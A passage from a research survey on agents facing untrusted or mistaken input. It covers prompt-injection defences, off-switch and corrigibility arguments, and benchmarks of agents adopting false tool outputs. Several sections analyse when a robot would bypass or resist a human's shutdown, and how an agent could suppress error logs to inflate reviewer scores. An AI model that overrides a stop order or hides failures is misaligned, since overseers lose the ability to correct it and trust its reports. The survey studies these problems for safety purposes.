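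These restrictions make some tasks impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

That exchange is worthwhile if attacks are frequent or harmful enough. As an invented example, suppose that a completed task is worth $1, that following an injected instruction loses $10,000, and that the model follows 0.2% of the injections it reads. If a share x of tasks contains an injection, the undefended agent earns an average of $0.84 − $20x per task. An agent with CaMeL earns $0.77 if the defence stops every attack, so CaMeL is the better choice when more than 0.35% of tasks contain an injection.

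### When the task depends on untrusted text

Some tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads. If there are only a few possible steps, the designer can write them all into the plan and have the agent use the text to choose among them. An attacker who controls the text can't add a step but can determine which one the agent takes. The designer should therefore estimate the plan's value as if an attacker were choosing the step.

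In the deletion example, suppose an attacker controls the backup tool's message and knows whether the backup is complete. The attacker will send "complete" only when the backup is incomplete, which happens 10% of the time. An agent that deletes the database on "complete" then loses 1,000 in those cases, for an average of −100. If it archives the database on "complete" instead, the average is −2, because a mistake loses only 20. If it ignores the message and always archives, the average is +5.2. An agent gains nothing by using a report that an attacker fully controls, so the best plan ignores it.

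The agent can ignore the message here because it has a good action that doesn't depend on what the message says. A customer-service agent that decides refunds can't ignore what customers write. Its designer can cap the refund a claim can trigger and send larger claims to a person, so a dishonest customer can't gain more than the cap.

The hardest requests are ones like "do what my landlord asks in this email". The designer can't list the plan's branches in advance, because the email supplies the actions. An agent with a fixed plan would have to refuse the task, while one with a flexible plan gives the sender control over what it does. Labels can show that a proposed action came from the email, but not whether the user would want it.

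The usual compromise is to let the agent act on the text but have it ask the user before doing anything that would be harmful or hard to undo. OpenAI tested models on realistic office work, using confusing instructions and permissions to provoke mistakes. Giving the model a policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate of data leaks did not fall. This may be partly because the model itself has to recognize when the policy applies, a check that the interpreter makes in CaMeL.

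Agents that operate a web browser face this difficulty at almost every step, because each page determines what they can click next. A developer can limit which sites the agent can visit and which accounts it can use. Within those limits, the agent's safety depends mainly on the model's training and on probes, whose success rates can change when attackers adapt.

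## Human instructions and answers as evidence

Many defences against planted text end with a question to the user. The user's reply can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the agent, because people misremember, misspeak or skim the question.

### Reports, wishes and permissions

Suppose a user writes, "Last night's backup finished. Delete the old database, and stop if I tell you to." The agent can treat the first sentence like a report about the world from any other source. The request to delete is evidence about what the user wants. There may be two old databases, or the user may have typed the wrong name, so the agent can hold a belief about which one the user means and update it.

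The request also gives permission, which no sensor reading can do. Before the message, the agent had no right to delete anything, and "stop" would withdraw the right it now has. An order to stop makes no claim, so it can be unwise but not false. An error model is well suited to the factual question of whether the order came from the database's owner. The dispute is over whether an agent that knows the owner has told it to stop may estimate the chance that the order is a mistake and carry on.

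A *corrigible* AI system accepts correction from its creators despite the incentives a rational agent has to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who ignores criticism and then uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid being fired. The power to fire an employee is useful largely because it works even when the employee disagrees with the reasons.

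An instruction can fail in one of these respects and be sound in the others. The GitLab engineer who deleted the live data had the authority to run the command and knew what he wanted, but he was wrong about which server he was using.

### What a choice reveals

To learn what people want from what they do, an agent needs a model of how they choose. The usual one is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes err, and err less often when more is at stake. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c from a set C as

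P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ over c′ in C of exp(β × r(c′)).

Here r(c) is the expected reward, to the person, of the robot behaviour that option c stands for. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. The agent can use the probability of the person's choice in Bayes' rule to update its belief about r, as it would use a sensor's error rate.

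For example, suppose a cleaning robot is 90% sure that its owner wants it to clean a rug. Cleaning the rug is worth +2 if she does and −2 if she doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. The owner switches the robot off. With β = 1, she would do this 88% of the time if she didn't want the rug cleaned and 12% of the time if she did, so the robot's probability that she doesn't want it cleaned rises from 0.10 to 0.45. With β = 3, it rises to 0.98. In the β = 1 case, cleaning still has an expected value of about +0.2, so a robot that treated the switch purely as evidence would prefer to clean the rug.

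Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of feedback fit this formula once the designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour that each option corresponds to. They call such feedback a *reward-rational choice*. With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was going to take.

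The set of options matters because people often leave it unstated. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and the formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with the alternatives. Similarly, studies have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected, so a punishment may mean only that they expected better. If the designer gets the options wrong, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a person's sensible choice.

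Even a person who never errs may not fully reveal their goal through their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling", which appears when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose a user deletes last year's logs. This might be the only good action if the goal is to remove personal data, but one of three equally good actions if the goal is to free disk space. If the agent initially considered the two goals equally likely, its belief that the user wants to remove personal data can rise to at most 0.75, however rational the user is.

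The Boltzmann model also describes mistaken beliefs poorly. It assumes that a person knows what each option will lead to, so it treats a choice with a very bad outcome for that person as very unlikely. The GitLab engineer's command did great damage, but it was a natural choice for someone who thought he was on the secondary server. An agent that assumed he knew the consequences would have taken the command as strong evidence that he wanted to erase the live data. Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot's model of the person is wrong, learning from feedback can produce a worse reward function than one a designer writes by hand.

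### Planners that consult people

A planner can include a person as a source it may query, and in the simplest version that person is never wrong. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) defines a POMDP in which the world produces no observations. At each step, the agent either acts or takes a fixed deduction from its reward to ask an *oracle*, which may be a human or a very accurate sensor, for the exact state. Separating questions from actions makes planning easier, and the paper reports solving a problem with hundreds of thousands of state-action pairs.

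*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) considers a robot that asks office workers where it is. The model gives each person a location, a probability of answering, a probability that an answer is correct, and a penalty for interrupting them. It also assumes that asking the same person again produces no new answer, so the robot can't correct a person's mistake by repeating the question. If nobody replies, the robot has to act on its current belief.

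In their test problem, the robot can head for either of two rooms and ends up in the intended one 75% of the time. It then makes a second move, which earns 10 if it suits the room and loses 10 if it doesn't. The person in room 2 answers 70% of the time and the person in room 3 answers 40% of the time. An answer costs the robot 1, while silence is free. If answers are always correct, you might expect the robot to head for room 2, where it is more likely to get help. Working through the probabilities gives the opposite result:

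| Plan | Chance of an answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Head for either room, don't ask | – | 5.0 |
| Head for room 2, then ask | 62.5% | 6.4 |
| Head for room 3, then ask | 47.5% | 8.0 |

Silence is also an observation. A robot that heads for room 3 and gets no reply becomes more confident that it is in room 3, because the person there seldom answers, while one that heads for room 2 and gets no reply becomes less sure where it is. The same reasoning applies to an agent that emails a manager for approval. An hour of silence is weak evidence of consent if the manager normally objects within minutes, and no evidence if the manager is on holiday, but the agent does not have permission in either case.

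The robot can learn how likely each person is to answer as it works. Rosenthal and colleagues started it with the assumption that nobody would ever answer, and after 5,000 runs it estimated the two availabilities at 67% and 41%. But a robot that doesn't know which room it is in doesn't know who failed to reply, so it can attribute some of an absent person's silence to someone who always answers and lower its estimate of that person's availability.

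People often tell a robot what to do instead of where it is. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* shows how to use such advice as an observation of the world. The agent calculates how often it would choose the suggested action in each possible state, and uses this as the probability of hearing the suggestion there. Hearing "turn left" then raises its belief in the states where turning left is a good idea. In simulations, this improved performance, and the agent could still cope with poor suggestions. The method assumes that the agent and the person advising it want the same thing, so it isn't suitable for advice from a stranger's web page.

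### A clarifying question

As an example with invented figures, suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the old customer database", and two databases fit that description. The agent believes there is a 0.7 probability that the user means database A and a 0.3 probability that they mean database B. Deleting the right one has a utility of 10, deleting the wrong one has a utility of -100, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. The agent can ask which one the user means, but asking reduces utility by 1. The user's answer is correct 90% of the time, whichever database they meant.

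If the agent deletes A at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. If it asks first, Bayes' rule gives:

| The user's answer | Chance of this answer | Belief that the answer is right | Value of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.66 | 0.955 | +5.0 |
| "B" | 0.34 | 0.794 | −12.6 |

The agent needs a belief above 100/110, or about 0.91, before it deletes anything, so it should delete A if the user answers "A" and neither database if the user answers "B". This plan has an expected value of 0.66 × 5.0 − 1 = +2.3.

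The agent acts on "A" but not on "B", even though the user is equally accurate about both, because "A" confirms what the agent already thought, while "B" contradicts it and leaves a 21% chance that the user misread the question. If the user answers "B", the agent should explain why it hasn't acted, because the user may know that B is the obvious choice and that the agent's prior was wrong.

Asking a single question is worthwhile only if answers are correct more than about 84% of the time. Above about 96%, the agent can act on either answer. The agent may also be able to consult an independent source, such as a colleague or the record of which database the company last used. If that source is 90% accurate and consulting it subtracts 1 from the payoff, the agent should consult it after either answer, which raises the plan's value to about 5.1.

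The wording of the question largely determines how informative the answer is. A user will answer "yes" to "Shall I delete the old customer database?" whichever database they have in mind, so the answer has no value to the agent, which still incurs a penalty of 1 for asking. "Do you mean the one last used in March, with 40,000 records?" includes details that would look wrong to the user if the agent had picked the wrong database.

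### The off-switch game

When the agent asks a clarifying question, its doubts can only make it more cautious than the user asked it to be. The dispute over authority is about cases where doubts about the user could lead the agent to go ahead against instructions.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that the right kind of uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept being switched off. The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It has three options:

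1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

The robot's goal is to maximize the human's reward, but it is unsure whether U, the action's value to her, is positive. If the human is rational and knows U, she allows the action only when it would benefit her. Waiting for her decision is then never worse than the robot's other options, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof is the same as the proof that free information never has negative value, because the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive. If a random event such as lightning switched the robot off, the robot would learn nothing about U and would have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

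The argument weakens if the human can err. As an illustration, suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 100 if it is bad, and that the human's decision is correct with the same probability in both cases:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, human always right | Waiting, human right 90% of the time | Accuracy at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
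| 0.90 | −1.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 91% |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 99% |

In the first row, switching off is better for the robot than acting at once, so the break-even point is where waiting is worth 0, the value of switching off. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good should bypass a human who is right 90% of the time, because she would block more good actions than bad ones.

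Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × P(human overrides the robot's best guess).

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on what the action is worth. The second term is what the expected loss would be if overrides were random.

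They accept that a robot should sometimes not defer. Their example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But the designer can also handle this case without any estimate of the toddler's accuracy, by giving a parent authority over the car and the toddler none. The car then has to identify who is pressing the switch, without judging whether pressing it is wise.

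A designer could also make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes the robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from.

### Whether robots should be obedient

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the analysis to a series of orders. The robot learns the human's preferences from her orders and can obey or disobey each one. They prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well as one that always obeys. They also prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational, because a robot that never disobeys can't correct her mistakes.

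The result is much less reassuring when the robot's model leaves something out. Suppose a robot scores three options on two features, as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the human puts on these features, the middle option is never strictly better than both of the others. If she orders it, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. But she might have a good reason that the robot's model doesn't include, such as a law requiring her to keep some of the records.

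In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

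How the robot learns also affects how obedient it is. A robot that uses maximum likelihood picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far. It obeys the first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice, and it acts the same way whatever level of rationality the designer assumed for the human. The Bayesian robot, which is optimal if its model is right, has neither property.

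Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to detect a bad model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and records how many of the orders, each taken alone, are consistent with its model. If many are not, the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until then.

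### Reasoning past a correction

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch is meant for the cases where the robot's model is wrong, and that these theorems fail in those cases. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ.

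The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it expects to gain 2 or 54. It makes the same choice even if it interprets the human's orders perfectly and learns the true θ. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the action loses 50. Even if every other case gained 2, the average would be −0.6. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the same faulty calculation leads it to ignore the button.

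The button works if the designer hard-codes the response, so that the robot shuts down whenever the human orders it to. The human can then achieve an average of +0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button is available, the faulty robot does so. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive, and neither is satisfactory:

- The designer can offer a large reward for shutting down. The robot then shuts down whether or not it is faulty and does nothing useful.
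- The designer can make shutting down worth exactly as much, by the robot's own estimate, as carrying on from the point where the button is available. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, but it fails if the robot gains even slightly, for instance by reusing the button's parts.

One reply is to give the robot a broader model, with extra features and a trial period to expose errors. Carey answers that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error will still resist correction if it has other kinds. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, verified module working correctly rather than on every probability and reward in the system being correct.

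A related objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, applies even when the program has no bugs. Deferring makes sense while the human knows something the robot doesn't. But the robot can learn from what people do, and once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it may have a reason to avoid being shut down before then. In the table for the off-switch game, a robot paired with a human who is right 90% of the time stops waiting once its confidence passes about 98.9%.

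Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an argument by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, against the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The post caricatures the danger as an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI might ask people about the colour because it is unsure which they prefer, but no answer about colours will stop it from making paperclips, because it is already certain of that goal.

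Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correcting, and that a rational agent could defer forever only by ignoring what it has learned. The critics accept the first point but say it assumes that the learning succeeded, which is uncertain. They want corrigibility as insurance in case the learning goes wrong, and an agent that has learned the wrong thing will be just as confident. If an agent is 99.9% sure of its actions but only 90% of them are good, it expects acting at once to be worth 9.9, when it is actually worth −1.0. Waiting for a human who is 90% accurate would be worth 7.1.

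Both sides' arguments are valid under their own assumptions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether designers can write down a model that includes the truth about what people want, and few designers could claim this today. That favours treating "stop" from the right person as a rule to obey, and using error models for reports, for ambiguous requests and for checking who sent the message. Obeying a mistaken "stop" usually causes some delay, whereas overriding a correct one can lead to whatever the person was trying to prevent. Where stopping is dangerous, as for a car on a motorway, the designer can decide in advance what stopping safely means.

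### People who see only part of what happened

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in the off-switch game that the human knows what the proposed action is worth. They leave for later work the case where the human has uncertain information about the robot's plans. In practice, the person approving an action often sees only a log or a summary, which the agent may have written.

In the first row of the off-switch table, 10% of proposed actions are harmful. If the reviewer recognized all of them, waiting would be worth 9.0. If only half of the harmful actions leave a visible warning in the log, the reviewer approves the other half, and waiting is worth 4.0. If the agent's summary leaves out every warning, the reviewer approves everything, and waiting is worth −1.0, the same as having no reviewer. The value drops even though the reviewer reasons perfectly well in all three cases.

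The problem is worse if developers use such approvals to train the agent. Suppose reviewers give a run a score of 1 if they see no error and 0 otherwise. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves its error messages visible gets an average score of 0.8. One that succeeds 70% of the time and suppresses its error messages gets 1.0, so training on these scores would favour the second agent. More reviewers wouldn't help, because they would all see the same log with the errors missing.

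A better error model can correct part of this mistake if the developer knows what the reviewers could see. A clean log from an agent that always suppresses errors is equally likely after success and failure, so it should leave the developer's belief unchanged. But the developer still has to find out whether the run succeeded, for example by inspecting the result directly.

Even a helpful agent may have a reason to limit what a person sees. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a user who chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If the agent presents all three, the user's choice is worth 2.6 on average. If the agent is sure which is best and presents only that one, the user gets 3. But the agent learns nothing from the user's acceptance, and if it was wrong about the best option, the user can't correct it. A developer can prevent this by requiring the agent to show the alternatives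 and storing logs where the agent can't edit them.

### Tests with ambiguous and mistaken users

Language-model agents often fail to settle an ambiguity before they act. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested them as in-car assistants with 58 tools and a user simulated by another language model. In 50 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous, such as a request to change the destination to Paris when several routes were available. The agent had to look for the answer in stored information, such as the user's preferences, and if it wasn't there, ask the user. It failed if it acted too early and got the wrong result, or if it asked about something it could have looked up.

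The researchers ran each task three times:

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 22% |

The gap between the columns suggests that the models can often resolve an ambiguity but don't do so reliably. On tasks where GPT-5's results were inconsistent, Kirmayr and colleagues attributed about 90% of its failures to acting or asking before it had gathered the available information. Reasoning at length before acting reduced other kinds of error but not this one.

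With only 50 tasks, small differences between models mean little. Mistakes by the simulated user also lowered, by 8 percentage points, the rate at which GPT-5 solved an ambiguous task in all five attempts. The results don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A model that often acts too early when choosing a route might be more careful about deleting a database.

CAR-bench tests how agents handle unclear users, but it doesn't cover users who are mistaken. An agent can resolve an unclear request by asking, because the user knows the answer. Asking wouldn't have helped with the GitLab engineer. If an agent had asked whether he wanted to wipe the directory on the secondary server, he would have sincerely said yes, and he had full authority to approve it. To catch the mistake, the agent would have had to check the name of the server it was connected to.

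## What language-model agents do with false tool outputs

An agent has to call a tool to check which server it is connected to, and that tool's output can also be false. Several research teams have planted errors in tool outputs and recorded how LLM agents responded.

### False search results, summaries and calculations

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools. They took a correct output from each tool and changed only the part that the answer depended on:

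- *Web search.* The agent answered factual questions, 418 in all, and could search repeatedly. Another language model rewrote the search results so that a plausible false answer fitted naturally into the text.
- *Sub-agent.* The agent had to summarize three documents and could delegate the reading to a second model. Each summary it got back contained one false main claim. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, named the wrong mechanism as its basis.
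- *Code executor.* The agent ran a program to evaluate an arithmetic expression. Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The *adoption rate* is how often the false content appears in the agent's final answer, out of the runs in which a tool returned it. The *override rate* is the same figure for items that the model got right without a tool in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages for the 14 models:

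| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after receiving false search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit.

The averages hide large differences between models. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false results and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. Both solved about 93% of the problems without a tool, so skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the difference.

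Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. Each adopted roughly half of the false answers, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

The problem persisted in more realistic tasks. When agents answered questions about a long document using a sub-agent's report, they adopted 94.7% of the false claims. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved over 98% of these tasks with correct tools, but between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

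Six models adopted 40.2% of the false results from their own code executor, but only 1.8% when a user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. For false search results, the rates were similar, at 75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user. Models may do a calculation themselves when a user gives them the result, but copy the result when they have just run a program. Tests that only put false statements into a prompt could therefore miss much of what happens when an agent calls a tool.

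### Doubts that don't reach the user

Across the search and code tests, agents warned users of a conflict in only 4.2% of the answers in which they adopted false content. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned far more often than the others, the figure is 1.5%.

Many of the agents seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its results were false than when they were correct. Running the same program again didn't help, because the distortion stayed the same within each problem. Calculating a sum with a known answer would have exposed the error, since every number in the output was distorted.

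The models' reasoning gives more direct evidence. The full reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the code runs where they adopted a false result, and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite provides only summaries of its reasoning. Of the summaries available for search runs where it adopted a false answer, 62.8% mentioned a conflict, and none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Summaries from two GPT models mentioned conflicts in only 4% to 15% of cases, but a summary can leave out a doubt that the full reasoning contains.

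### When a false tool is worse than none

Comparing correct tool outputs with false ones shows how much errors hurt, but not whether the agent would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents whose tools returned accurate evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. Only the content of the tool outputs changed, while the prompt, available actions and step limit stayed the same.

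The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages. The misleading evidence consisted of passages from pages the agent had not requested. The HotpotQA scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Accurate evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
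|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Maths with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, misleading evidence was worse than none. With a better search tool, Qwen's HotpotQA score rose to 54.9 when the evidence was accurate but barely changed when it was misleading. Subtler errors did nearly as much harm, and Qwen scored 9.5 when searches returned only pages on related topics that did not support the answer.

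The version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024, and the Qwen and Llama models are from the same period, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models would fail in this way. A low score also doesn't always mean that the agent believed something false. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the evidence was misleading, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking for an answer.

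The table gives a rough idea of when an agent should stop using a tool. Suppose the evidence in each session is either all accurate or all misleading. Search would then improve Qwen2.5-7B's performance on HotpotQA as long as fewer than 56% of sessions were misleading. The limit for GPT-4o would be 21%, because it can answer more of the questions from memory.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple fixes with 30%, 50% or 70% of the outputs corrupted. Warning the model in its prompt that tools might be unreliable raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The other fix ran each search twice and discarded the result unless the two copies largely matched. No corrupted result passed this check, but it raised Qwen's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by up to 4.8.

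Rejecting false evidence seems to help only if the agent has a good fallback. With 70% of outputs corrupted, the double search raised Qwen's success rate by 27.4 percentage points on the 73 questions it could answer from memory, and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, so it had almost nothing to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because the results did not consistently meet their preset significance threshold.

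The double search must also have rejected many accurate results because the other copy was corrupted. With half of the outputs corrupted, it accepted 23% of results, which is close to the 25% chance that two independent copies are both accurate. A persistent error would pass the check because both copies would contain it.

### One false output and many

Agents do much better when the errors stop. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, the first search returned misleading evidence and later searches returned accurate evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 when it had no evidence.

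*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined recovery from a single error in more detail. The researchers took successful HotpotQA runs, altered one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. They produced 3,175 altered runs, using three models and six kinds of alteration. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 71% to 78% of the time.

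Most of these recoveries were silent. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The user then gets a correct answer but no reason to stop relying on the faulty source. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually missed fluent false statements.

The high recovery rate is compatible with the failures that Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found. After a single error, the next accurate output can contradict it. In Yang and colleagues' search test, every search returned the same false answer, so further searches could only confirm it. Zhang and colleagues found that one false output at the start affected GPT-4o much less than continued errors, which made it fail. The recovery study also used only runs that had originally succeeded, so the agents were known to be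 able to answer the questions.

Errors that occur naturally may also do less damage than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to interpret images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before the call and the tool then returned a wrong output. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This figure is approximate because a model judged which outputs were wrong. These agents could also check the output against the image, while an agent reading search results usually has no similar check.

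### Error messages and silent failures

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared false values with failures that the agent could see. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent has to find by searching. The researchers replaced some of the tools an agent would need with ones that returned an error message, returned a wrong value with no sign of an error, or did a different job from the one the agent needed. At least one working route to the answer always remained.

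Silent wrong values lowered accuracy the most in every model tested with each type of failure. When the researchers mixed the three types, agents passed on a silent wrong value to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4), but never passed on an error message. Agents hardly ever chose the tools that did a different job, which suggests that they read tool descriptions more critically than tool outputs.

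Error messages helped only partly, because the agent still had to find another route. Some agents kept looking for tools that could use the result the failed tool should have produced. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks when no tools were replaced, around 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. In most of its failures it gave up, although it was told in the prompt that every task had a solution. Telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points for most models.

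In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on a mixture of tool faults: failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant padding. They used a language model to generate the faults and adjusted its instructions so that the faults would lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The scores below are for τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with the models reasoning before they act.

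| Model | No added noise | Confusing user messages | Tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Tool faults lowered scores more than confusing users did on these tasks, but on VitaBench, a second set of interactive tasks, the two had about the same effect. GPT-5.2's score, for example, fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with either. The scores combine all five kinds of fault, so they don't show how much of the loss came from false values. The drops probably also overstate the effect of ordinary faults, because the researchers selected faults that lowered scores.

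### Tools that stop working during a session

A tool can also work for a while and then fail. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which the card-sorting rule changes without warning. An agent handled scheduling tasks over 90 turns with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked at any time. The group that worked changed after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. A tool from the wrong group returned a plain failure message, so the agent could see at once that it should try another group.

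The table gives the share of turns in which the agent completed its task after turn 40:

| Model | Working group stays the same | An earlier group works again | A new group starts working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

In nearly all of the failed turns in the last column, the agent never called a tool from the working group. MiMo readily returned to a group that had worked before but often failed to try one that hadn't. GPT-5.5 did best partly because it hedged by calling tools from all three groups in about half of its turns after a new group started working. This uses more calls but is a reasonable precaution when the working group might change again.

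Ye then instructed the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Before this instruction, GPT-5.5 missed a newly working group in 18% of turns and DeepSeek in 36%. The instruction reduced both rates to zero, but Gemini's fell only from 61% to 52%, and MiMo's rose from 34% to 44%. The more capable models could therefore follow the rule when given it, although they had not adopted it themselves.

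### Attempts to reduce adoption

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies. They first added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The table shows accuracy when the tool outputs were correct and adoption when they were false.

| Instruction | Search accuracy | Search adoption | Sub-agent accuracy | Sub-agent adoption | Code adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
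| Compare outputs with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 93.3% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

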